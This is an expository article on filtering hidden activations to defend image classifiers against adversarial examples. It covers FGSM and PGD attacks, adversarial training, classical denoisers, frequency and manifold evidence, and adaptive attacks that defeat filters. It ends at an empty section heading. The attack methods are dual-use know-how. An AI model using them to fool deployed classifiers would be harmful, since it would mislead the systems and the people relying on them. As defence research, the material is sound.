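# Denoising hidden activations as a defence against adversarial examples

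## Adversarial attacks and classical denoising

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Changing the pixels of a panda photograph by an amount too small to see made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label it a gibbon with high confidence.

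One family of defences treats the adversarial alteration as noise. It tries to remove that noise with tools that engineers have used for decades on photographs and recordings, such as blurs, medians, thresholds and averages over similar patches. Unusually, these defences apply the filters to the hidden activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

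### From an image to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. A convolutional network slides small windows of learned weights, or kernels, across that grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the kernel's weights and adds up the products. For kernel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, a typical layer computes

$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} K_k(u,v,c)\, x(i+u,\, j+v,\, c)\Big),$$

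where $c$ runs over the channels, $b_k$ is a learned constant, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. The results for one kernel, each left at the position where it arose, form a feature map: a grid laid out like the image, with large values wherever the picture matches the kernel's pattern. A layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps, one per channel.

For example, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, takes an input 227 pixels high, 227 wide and 3 channels deep. Its first layer has 96 kernels, which measure 11 by 11 and move four pixels at a time, so each produces a 55 by 55 feature map. The layer's output is 55 × 55 × 96, or 290,400 numbers. Later convolutional layers apply their own kernels to the previous layer's feature maps, and pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A final linear layer converts the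 remaining values into one score per class (the logits), and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

Latent space is the space in which these hidden activations lie. Each layer has its own. If the 290,400 numbers are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of 290,400 dimensions. Researchers often use the distance between two points as a proxy for how different the images look. Goodfellow and his co-authors noted that adversarial examples undermine this idea, since a network may assign two images that a person cannot tell apart to entirely different classes.

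### Small changes that follow the gradient

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write an adversarial example as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$ in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems, where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. The attacker must keep $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound. What the bound permits depends on the norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, every pixel value may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, the bound applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels. Papers quote $\epsilon$ on different scales, commonly as 8 or 16 out of 256 brightness levels, or as a fraction such as 0.3 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

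Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's output is the dot product $w^\top x$ of weights and inputs. If the attacker sets $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the change to every pixel moves the output in the same direction, and the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. For an input of AlexNet's size ($n$ = 154,587), weights all of size 0.01, and $\epsilon$ = 0.007, the value in the panda example, the output moves by about 10.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.03, which is nearly 400 times smaller.

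Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were linear enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the weights with the gradient of the training loss $L$, which tells the attacker how each pixel affects the network's error on the true label $y$:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

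with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. One gradient computation is enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.25 raised the error rate of a deep network to 89.4%, and that of a shallow classifier to 99.9%.

FGSM is quick and rather crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design goal was speed, not the smallest change that does the job. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

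$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each iteration recomputes the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$. The operator $\Pi$ then projects the result back onto the allowed set $x+S$. Under $L_\infty$, this clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the bound and may repeat the attack from several such points.

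A PGD attack can be made stronger by running more steps, so a defence's results depend partly on how many were used. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran PGD for 10 to 2,000 steps in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became the standard test.

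### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Guo and colleagues place grey-box attackers between the two, such as those who know the architecture but not the weights.

A black-box attacker can succeed without the target network's gradients because adversarial examples transfer: an image made to fool one network often fools another. The attacker trains a substitute network, makes adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target. Their success depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues trained a robust classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with $\epsilon$ = 8 out of 256. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Seven-step PGD on the network's own gradients cut that to 50.0%,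 and twenty steps cut it to 45.8%. When the seven-step examples came from an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a copy trained only on clean images, it was 86.0%, close to the accuracy without an attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

The attacker's goal varies too. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, and it follows the gradient the other way, lowering the loss for that target:

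$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{target})\big).$$

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse is not true. Xie and colleagues used random targets among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, so their figures measure robustness to a narrower kind of attack than untargeted figures would.

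An attacker may know everything about a classifier but nothing about the filter in front of it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of attack in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, using the gradients of the classifier without the denoiser. They called the attacks "white-box" but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker knows the whole defence, including the filter, and designs the attack around it.

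### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the main alternative to filtering, and the two are often combined. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight in training and reduced their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control that bears directly on the noise analogy, they trained on random pixel noise of the same maximum size. This barely changed the error, which was 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise.

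Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its standard form,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, researchers run PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, update the weights on the resulting images, and repeat. Xie and colleagues used 30 PGD steps per update, which multiplies the computation about thirtyfold, and needed 38 hours on 128 graphics processors to train a 101-layer network. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on them after normal training, compared with the 87.3% above. Many researchers also train their filtered networks adversarially, so the fair comparison is with the same network adversarially trained without the filter.

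### Signal plus noise

Classical denoising starts from a simple equation. The observation $z$ is a clean signal $u$ plus noise $e$:

$$z = u + e.$$

The noise is usually assumed to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and independent from pixel to pixel, as in *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024). A denoiser is a function that takes the noisy image $z$ and returns an estimate of the clean image $u$.

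The equation alone does not determine the answer. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023), in *Image Denoising*, make the point with a short calculation: ask for the $u$ that makes the observation most probable, and the solution is $u = z$, the noisy image unchanged. To get further, one has to know something about clean images that is not true of noise. Bayesian denoisers write that knowledge as a penalty $\rho(u)$, low for plausible images and high for implausible ones, and minimise

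$$\frac{\|u - z\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \rho(u).$$

The first term keeps the estimate near the observation, and the second pulls it towards images of the expected kind. Different penalties give different filters. For example, with $\rho(u) = \lambda |u|$ for a single coefficient, the minimum lies at $\mathrm{sign}(z)\max(|z| - \lambda\sigma^2, 0)$. This filter, called soft thresholding or shrinkage, sets coefficients with magnitude below the threshold $\lambda\sigma^2$ to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by that amount.

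Decades of work on penalties and on more direct recipes come down to a handful of differences between signal and noise:

- Smoothness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while independent noise jumps about, so a low-pass filter such as a local mean or a Gaussian blur keeps the slow variation and weakens the fast. Averaging $k$ equally bright pixels divides the noise variance by $k$; averaging across an edge smears the edge.
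- Rarity of outliers. Some noise hits a few pixels hard and spares the rest, and the median of a small window discards a lone extreme value that a mean would spread around.
- Repetition within an image. Bricks, leaves and stretches of sky recur, and noise does not. Buades, Coll and Morel (2011), in *Non-Local Means Denoising*, replace each pixel with an average of pixels that resemble it, wherever in the image they lie, and the common version of the method judges resemblance by comparing the small patches around them.
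- Sparsity in a suitable basis. Wavelets describe a signal as a coarse outline plus details at finer and finer scales. As a set of lecture slides, *Wavelet-Based Signal Estimation*, explains, certain signals need only a few large wavelet coefficients, whereas noise shows up as many small ones, so a threshold separates the two.
- Closeness to typical data. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel grids. Noise pushes an image off that region, and Milanfar and Delbracio describe denoising as an approximate projection back onto it. Neural denoisers learn the region from examples.

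Such a filter can have provable guarantees when its assumptions hold. In *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, Donoho analysed a rule that he and Iain Johnstone had proposed in 1992, which moves every wavelet coefficient towards zero by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This is roughly the size of the largest coefficient expected from noise alone. He proved that the denoised signal is, with high probability, at least as smooth as the true signal, and that its average squared error is close to the lowest any method could achieve.

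These guarantees do not apply when their assumptions fail. Buades, Coll and Morel (2010), in *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle*, observed that most denoisers perform very well on images that match their model but fail in general. Unlike the random noise Donoho assumed, an adversarial perturbation depends on the image, and the attacker computes it from the network that the filter is meant to protect. It may still differ from the signal in one of the listed ways, but this has to be measured because the classical theory does not establish it.

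### From pixels to features

The first denoising defences cleaned the image before it reached the classifier. Liao and colleagues list median, averaging and Gaussian filters, JPEG compression, and autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones. Researchers turned to hidden activations because white-box attackers could bypass many of these filters, and because the small perturbation left after filtering grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues' denoiser still edited pixels, but they trained it to make the classifier's late activations match those of the clean image, rather than to match the pixels themselves.

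Xie and colleagues moved the denoising filter from the input image to the network's hidden features. They pointed out that the perturbation bound limits changes to pixels but not the resulting changes to features. They compared feature maps from the middle of a 50-layer network for a photograph of a digital clock and for an adversarial version, which the network labelled a space heater. Strong activations appeared mostly on informative parts of the clean photograph, but they also appeared across irrelevant regions of the adversarial one, making its feature map look noisy. A perturbation that is nearly invisible in the image might therefore be easier to recognise and remove in the hidden layers. The evidence for this was visual, and Xie and colleagues admitted that they had found the noise difficult to quantify.

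Denoising feature maps also had practical advantages. A feature map is a grid, so a filter written for photographs runs on it with little change, one channel at a time or on all channels together. A filter inside the network can train with the other layers, so the layers before it can learn to produce features that survive filtering, and the layers after it can learn to use the filtered features.

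*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes later modules of this kind. Some rebalance the low and high spatial frequencies of feature maps, and others suppress whole channels that seem to carry the attack. Kim and colleagues objected that the suspect features may still hold useful information. Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration, splits features into robust and non-robust parts and adjusts the non-robust part instead of discarding it.

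## Where adversarial perturbations lie

If nine neighbouring values in a feature map carry independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{9} = \sigma/3$. But if an attacker raises all nine values by $\epsilon$, the average also rises by $\epsilon$, so the filter removes none of the perturbation. A median filter would not remove any either. When $\sigma = \epsilon$, the two disturbances are about equally large, since the square root of the summed squares is about $3\epsilon$ for both. Averaging affects them differently because the attacker's changes all go in the same direction, while the noise varies independently from value to value. If the attacker had raised five values by $\epsilon$ and lowered the other four by $\epsilon$, the average would have changed by only $\epsilon/9$.

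An attacker who knows about the filter gets the aligned pattern for free. If the later layers depend on the nine values $v_1, \dots, v_9$ only through their average $\bar v$, then for every $i$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \frac{1}{9}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar v}.$$

All nine gradients have the same sign, so a step like FGSM's pushes all nine values the same way. (A real attacker changes pixels, and can only reach feature values that some allowed image produces. That makes the job harder but leaves the principle intact.)

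Work on feature denoising has relied on four assumptions about how a perturbation differs from the signal: it grows through the layers, appears as activation in irrelevant regions, is high-frequency, and lies outside the set of clean data. The evidence is stronger for some of these assumptions than for others.

### Growth through the layers

Growth is the best supported of the four. Liao and colleagues measured it as a relative change. For a perturbed image $x_p$ and the activations $f_l$ at layer $l$, they computed

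$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

and averaged it over 30 adversarial images with $\epsilon$ = 16 out of 256. The network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At the top layer, the relative change was far larger than the change that Gaussian noise produced.

They also traced adversarial images after a denoiser had cleaned the pixels. On attacks with the same bound, a U-net, a denoising network with shortcuts from its early layers to its late ones, cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164. The remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, and at the top layer it was close to the change from the untreated attack. Accuracy was 13.8%, against 14.4% with no denoiser. A cruder autoencoder left images more than twice as far from the clean ones, at 0.0360, but accuracy was 36.7%, so pixel distance was a poor guide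 to how the classifier would perform.

The perturbation's growth through the layers was part of the case for filtering inside the network, but it also counts against doing so. The Gaussian baseline shows that the layers amplify some disturbances more than others. They amplify the directions that the attack found by following the gradient, which the network also uses to tell classes apart. Once the perturbation is large, it may look less like noise and more like evidence for another class.

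Measurements on vision transformers are consistent with this. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a vector, and mix information between the vectors in every layer. An extra vector, the class token, gathers the information that the final classifier uses. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared a 12-layer transformer's vectors for 500 pairs of clean and perturbed images, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In layers 0 to 2, 80–100% of patch vectors scored between 0.8 and 1. Similarity fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the perturbed image's class token also moved towards that of a target image from another class.

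Some of that late jump follows from the choice of attack, which changes the image until its final class token matches the target's, but this doesn't explain the slow start. The feed-forward blocks, which process each patch vector separately, diverged from their clean values earlier in the network than the attention blocks, which mix information between patches. The sums that carry each layer's input forward stayed closer to their clean values, even in late layers.

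The regrowth raises the question of how much of a perturbation a filter would have to remove. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They favoured the defender by assuming that it knows the perturbation exactly and can delete parts of it without changing the clean image. The classifier was a 152-layer network with 79% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. For FGSM with $\epsilon$ = 8, deleting a random half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%. Adding Gaussian noise to clean images had no obvious effect.

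The linear model from the previous section shows why a small part of the perturbation is enough. A sign perturbation moved that model's output by about 10.8. A random fifth of the perturbation still moves it by about 2.2, because all the remaining pixel changes shift the output in the same direction. That is more than 70 times the typical effect of random changes to all the pixels.

Niu and colleagues repeated the deletion in latent space, using the encoder of an autoencoder. They set random parts of the difference between the encoded adversarial and clean images to zero. Against PGD, removing a quarter of the difference barely changed accuracy, and removing three quarters brought it to about 48%. A good filter would pick out the harmful parts rather than delete at random, but one that only halves the perturbation is unlikely to achieve much.

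### Activation in irrelevant regions

Besides the digital clock, Xie and colleagues showed the same pattern in several other pairs of feature maps from the same stage of the same network. They also showed feature maps of adversarial images just before and just after a filter inside an adversarially trained network. After the filter, much of the stray activation was gone, and what remained was mainly on the object.

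Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to quantify because it was difficult to compare one model with another. Adding a filter and retraining the network changes the size and distribution of all its features, so a smaller difference between clean and adversarial feature maps could mean less noise or just smaller features. Adversarial training causes the same problem. Dividing by the size of the clean features, as Liao and colleagues did, corrects for overall scale but not for a change in what the features represent. Xie and colleagues still believed that the noisy appearance of the maps was real.

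Their interpretation also assumes that strong activation marks meaningful content, which they described as a common hypothesis. The pictures compare adversarial images only with clean ones. Maps for images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbation would have helped to show whether only attacks cause the stray activation.

There is some evidence that whether attacked feature maps look noisy depends on the network. Niu and colleagues compared feature maps from their classifier with maps from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images. The attack left visible noise in the classifier's maps but not in the autoencoder's. That makes sense if the stray activations are the classifier's responses to patterns it has learned to use, since the attack targeted only the classifier. A filter designed around Xie and colleagues' pictures may therefore have little to remove in a different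 kind of latent space.

Islam and colleagues' transformer study provides the closest thing to a count. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient and summing over patches. They then measured what share of the top-scoring neurons for a perturbed image were not among the top-scoring neurons for the clean version. With the top 2% of neurons, this share was low in layers 0 to 2, reached 30–40% in the middle layers and peaked at 60–70% in the late ones, before dropping in the last layer or two. So the attack does involve many new neurons, but the count doesn't show where in the image they respond. It also covers only one architecture, so the problem of comparing models remains.

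### High or low frequency

Blurring a feature map makes sense if the perturbation varies faster across the grid than the signal does. Researchers came to believe this largely because early defences that blurred or compressed images had some success. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that this inference was faulty. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, and the methods did much worse on larger datasets. Also, one can remove the high frequencies from an adversarial image and see whether the label recovers, but one can't test the low frequencies in the same way, because removing them destroys the information that the label depends on.

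Niu and colleagues avoided that problem by filtering only the perturbation. They used a wavelet transform to split it into a low band for coarse variation and three high bands for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. They then deleted some of the bands, reassembled the rest and added the result to the clean image. Accuracy under PGD was as follows:

| Deleted from the perturbation | $\epsilon$ = 8 | $\epsilon$ = 4 | $\epsilon$ = 2 | $\epsilon$ = 1 |
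|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 2% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Any one high band | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1–2% |
| Low band and two high bands | 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Deleting the perturbation's three high bands while keeping its low band was also not enough to restore accuracy. Either part can fool the classifier without the other, and accuracy recovers only when both are mostly removed. Niu and colleagues concluded that defences should treat several bands at once. A real filter cannot do this as cleanly, because it acts on the image and the perturbation together, and the low band contains the outline of the picture. The low band is also fairly wide, since a single wavelet split assigns it the lower half of the frequencies in each direction.

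To find which perturbation frequencies a network is vulnerable to, Maiya and colleagues took the gradient of its highest class score with respect to the perturbation and split it into cosine waves of different frequencies. In normally trained networks, high frequencies dominated on CIFAR-10, while low and middle frequencies dominated on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. Adversarial training shifted the gradient towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10 and concentrated it further in the low and middle frequencies on the other two datasets. The pattern held for two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and persisted when the images were resized, so Maiya and colleagues attributed it to the dataset.

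They also ran PGD with its gradient restricted to a single frequency. High-frequency attacks were more effective on normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and low-frequency attacks were more effective after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the trend. In another experiment, which gives some indication of how much a filter can remove without hurting accuracy, they trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies missing. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, then, the frequencies most important to the attacker overlap heavily with those most important to the classifier.

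The architecture matters as well as the dataset. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed finished adversarial images through low-pass filters of increasing bandwidth. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images rose to around 40% as the filter let through more of the image, then fell to zero as it let through the rest of the perturbation. At low bandwidths, these networks were nearly as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones. Vision transformers were already 10–20 points less accurate on adversarial images at low bandwidths, and the gap widened quickly as bandwidth increased. The researchers found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attacks, including AutoAttack. They traced the attacks' effect to middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks,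 and to low and middle frequencies in transformers.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result for convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues found the low and middle frequencies more important. The most likely reason is that the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked which parts of a finished perturbation fool the network, while Maiya and colleagues asked which frequencies the network is sensitive to and whether an attack confined to them succeeds. The second question is probably more important for a defender, because an attacker can change the perturbation. Chen and colleagues suggested that filtering out the middle and high frequencies could protect convolutional networks, but the best accuracy was about 40%, even against attacks that did not take the filter into account.

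Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, built perturbations that are smooth by design. They start from an ordinary attack that finds a nearby adversarial image $x_p$. The direction $w$ perpendicular to the decision boundary at that point is the quickest way across, and it usually contains a lot of fine detail. They blur it with a low-pass filter $g$ and travel along the blurred direction $g * w$ until they reach the (approximately flat) boundary:

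$$r = \frac{w^\top (x_p - x)}{w^\top (g * w)}\,(g * w).$$

The real boundary is curved, so the method repeats the step until the label changes, clipping pixel values to keep them in range without adding sharp edges. It works as long as the blurred direction is not perpendicular to $w$, but the more of $w$ the blur removes, the smaller the denominator and the larger the perturbation.

On ImageNet, a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels roughly doubled the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation for a 101-layer network, from 0.28 to 0.55. On CIFAR-10, the same blur raised it from 0.21 to 1.60 for an 18-layer network. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 networks react mostly to high frequencies, although 2 pixels is also a larger fraction of the width of a 32-pixel image. Even when the blur was as wide as the image, so that the perturbation added nearly the same value to every pixel of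 a colour channel, the attack still fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers on half the images.

Smooth perturbations also got past defences that had stopped most ordinary ones, even though the attacker knew nothing of the defence. Against the denoiser of Liao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 9.3% of images, while the smooth attack succeeded on 43.7% to 66.2%, with more smoothing giving more success. Against adversarial training with PGD examples, the success rate rose from 21.0% to between 57.2% and 72.8%. Smoothness probably does not explain the whole increase, because smoother perturbations are also larger. *SmoothFool* sets no fixed bound on perturbation size in these tests, and it justifies the extra size by noting that people notice smooth changes less.

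### Off the set of clean data

Clean images occupy a thin region of input space called the data manifold. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) assumes that an adversarial perturbation must push an image off this manifold because it makes no meaningful change to the image. If so, a defender could undo the attack by moving the image back onto the manifold.

Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset of letters from a program that controls the font, position, rotation and scale, so they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked classifiers with PGD and found, for each adversarial image, the closest image that the program could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation pointed almost straight off the manifold. They found the same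 in a rougher test on handwritten characters, where they estimated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

Photographs have no such program, so Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. They flattened it locally around each test image and split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They then calculated the ratio of the whole perturbation's length to the length of the part along the manifold. For random noise this ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ is the dimension of the manifold.

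| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio for random noise | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length ratio for PGD perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Share of the attack's effect from the part along the manifold | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Size of attack needed along the manifold, relative to a free attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

Adversarial perturbations leave the manifold about as much as random noise does, and slightly less on two of the three datasets. This is expected, because nearly every direction in a space with so many dimensions leads off the manifold. The small share of the effect is also expected, because for a linear classifier and a perturbation along its gradient, the share equals one over the squared length ratio, which is 7%, 3% and 3% for the three datasets.

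The last row shows that networks are easier to fool off the manifold than on it. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training images off the manifold. Training therefore doesn't penalise steep slopes there, and steep slopes let the network separate the classes with only shallow bends in its decision boundary.

A perfect projection onto the manifold would thus remove almost all of a typical attack. A learned projection has to estimate the manifold, and its errors can be larger than the perturbation. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder, which covered only two classes, moved clean images by an average $L_2$ distance of 7.88, compared with about 0.30 for an adversarial perturbation. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) stresses how hard it is to tell whether a given image is on the manifold, and notes that defences that assume adversarial examples lie off it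 have a poor record.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the mismatch from the network's side. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. From many such images they estimated how many dimensions the class fills, using

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

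where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th principal direction. The answer was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10, and another estimator gave about 20. The random starting points must contribute to the high figure, but that is close to their point: from almost anywhere in pixel space, an image that the network confidently calls a cat is a short walk away. Across 18 networks, those whose classes filled fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

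An attacker can also stay on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an attack on artificial data that lie on a sphere. The attack projects back onto the sphere after every PGD step, so each candidate remains a valid data point of the original class. Stutz and colleagues changed the latent code of a generative model instead of the pixels, and found adversarial images that differed from the originals in meaningful ways, such as a missing tail on a handwritten 8. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an attack that suppresses the off-manifold part of the perturbation while staying within the usual bound.

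Nearly all of this concerns pixels, but a feature filter depends on the assumption holding in latent space. The transformer measurements there are discouraging because, in the last layers, the representations of Islam and colleagues' perturbed images moved towards that of a clean image from another class. A filter that pulled those features towards the nearest clean data could therefore produce features of the wrong class.

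### What each assumption predicts

Most of these measurements come from attacks on networks without an internal filter, so at best they predict how well a filter will work against an attacker who does not know about it.

If the perturbation grows back after filtering, removing part of it at a single layer should help little. Filtering at several depths should help more, as should training that makes the later layers less sensitive to what remains. Choosing where to filter involves a trade-off, because the perturbation is small and hard to pick out in early layers, but by the late layers, where it is large, it already resembles another class.

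The best filter for removing stray activations depends on their shape. A median filter should remove isolated spikes. Non-local averaging should help when real content recurs across the feature map and the stray activation does not. Setting small values to zero should help least, because Xie and colleagues' pictures show stray activations comparable in strength to the real ones.

Given the frequency results, a blur should appear most effective on normally trained convolutional networks and on CIFAR-10, which many of the early tests used. It should be less effective on ImageNet, on transformers and after adversarial training. A smooth attack should get through the blur in all of these settings.

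If adversarial perturbations lie off the data manifold, a learned projection onto the manifold should remove them better than any fixed filter, as long as the projection's errors are small compared with the perturbation. The projection should work better near the network's input than near its output, and it should lose much of its advantage against attacks that stay close to clean data.

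## Testing filters against attackers who know them

Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with their average $\bar v$, and the layers after it compute the score $3v_1 - 2v_2$. An attacker who wants to raise the score, but computes gradients without the filter, adds $\epsilon$ to $v_1$ and subtracts $\epsilon$ from $v_2$. This would raise the unfiltered network's score by $5\epsilon$, but with the filter in place the two changes cancel and the score stays the same. An attacker who includes the filter sees that the score is now $3\bar v - 2\bar v = \bar v$, and adds $\epsilon$ to both values to raise it by $\epsilon$. The filter therefore makes the attack five times weaker, whereas testing only the first attack would suggest that it stops attacks completely.

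Researchers learned this mostly from filters applied to pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all presented at a single machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen more. The designers of nearly all thirteen had tested them with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

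### Differentiating through the filter

Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the filter and $f$ the network behind it. The chain rule gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

The matrix $J_g$ holds the derivatives of the filter's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a blur, this matrix is fixed, and standard deep-learning software does the multiplication automatically. The gradient is zero for patterns that the blur removes, so the attacker uses the whole perturbation bound on patterns that pass through.

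Some filters look harder to differentiate than they are. The robust sparse Fourier transform, which Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) proposed in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, defends against attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount (a bound in the $L_0$ norm). It assumes that a clean image needs only $k$ large coefficients in a cosine basis and that the attacker changed at most $t$ pixels. Given the attacked image $z$, it alternates between two estimates:

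$$\hat u \leftarrow H_k\big(F(z - e)\big), \qquad e \leftarrow H_t\big(z - F^{-1}\hat u\big).$$

Here $F$ is the cosine transform, $\hat u$ estimates the clean coefficients, $e$ estimates the attacker's changes, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A classifier trained on images compressed to $k$ coefficients then labels the result.

Bafna and colleagues tested the filter on an $L_0$ attack by Carlini and Wagner that did not take the filter into account. The attack cut accuracy to 0%, and the filter restored it to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. They also proved that the recovered coefficients stay close to the true ones whichever pixels the attacker changes, provided the image is sparse enough and the changes are few enough. This does not guarantee the right label, and they acknowledged that some adversarial examples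 might remain within the recovery error. They thought it was unclear how anyone would find these examples, because they considered the filter non-differentiable.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the filter was differentiable after all, because the gradient passes through the largest coefficients, which the filter keeps. They rewrote the filter in software that computes gradients and ran the same $L_0$ attack on the filter and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against 15 for a network with no defence. It has no fixed bound, so the result is the size of the change rather than an accuracy. They had doubted the defence before the test because it was claimed to keep over 75% accuracy with 55 MNIST pixels changed, while 25 are enough to change how people read a digit.

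### Filters with no useful gradient

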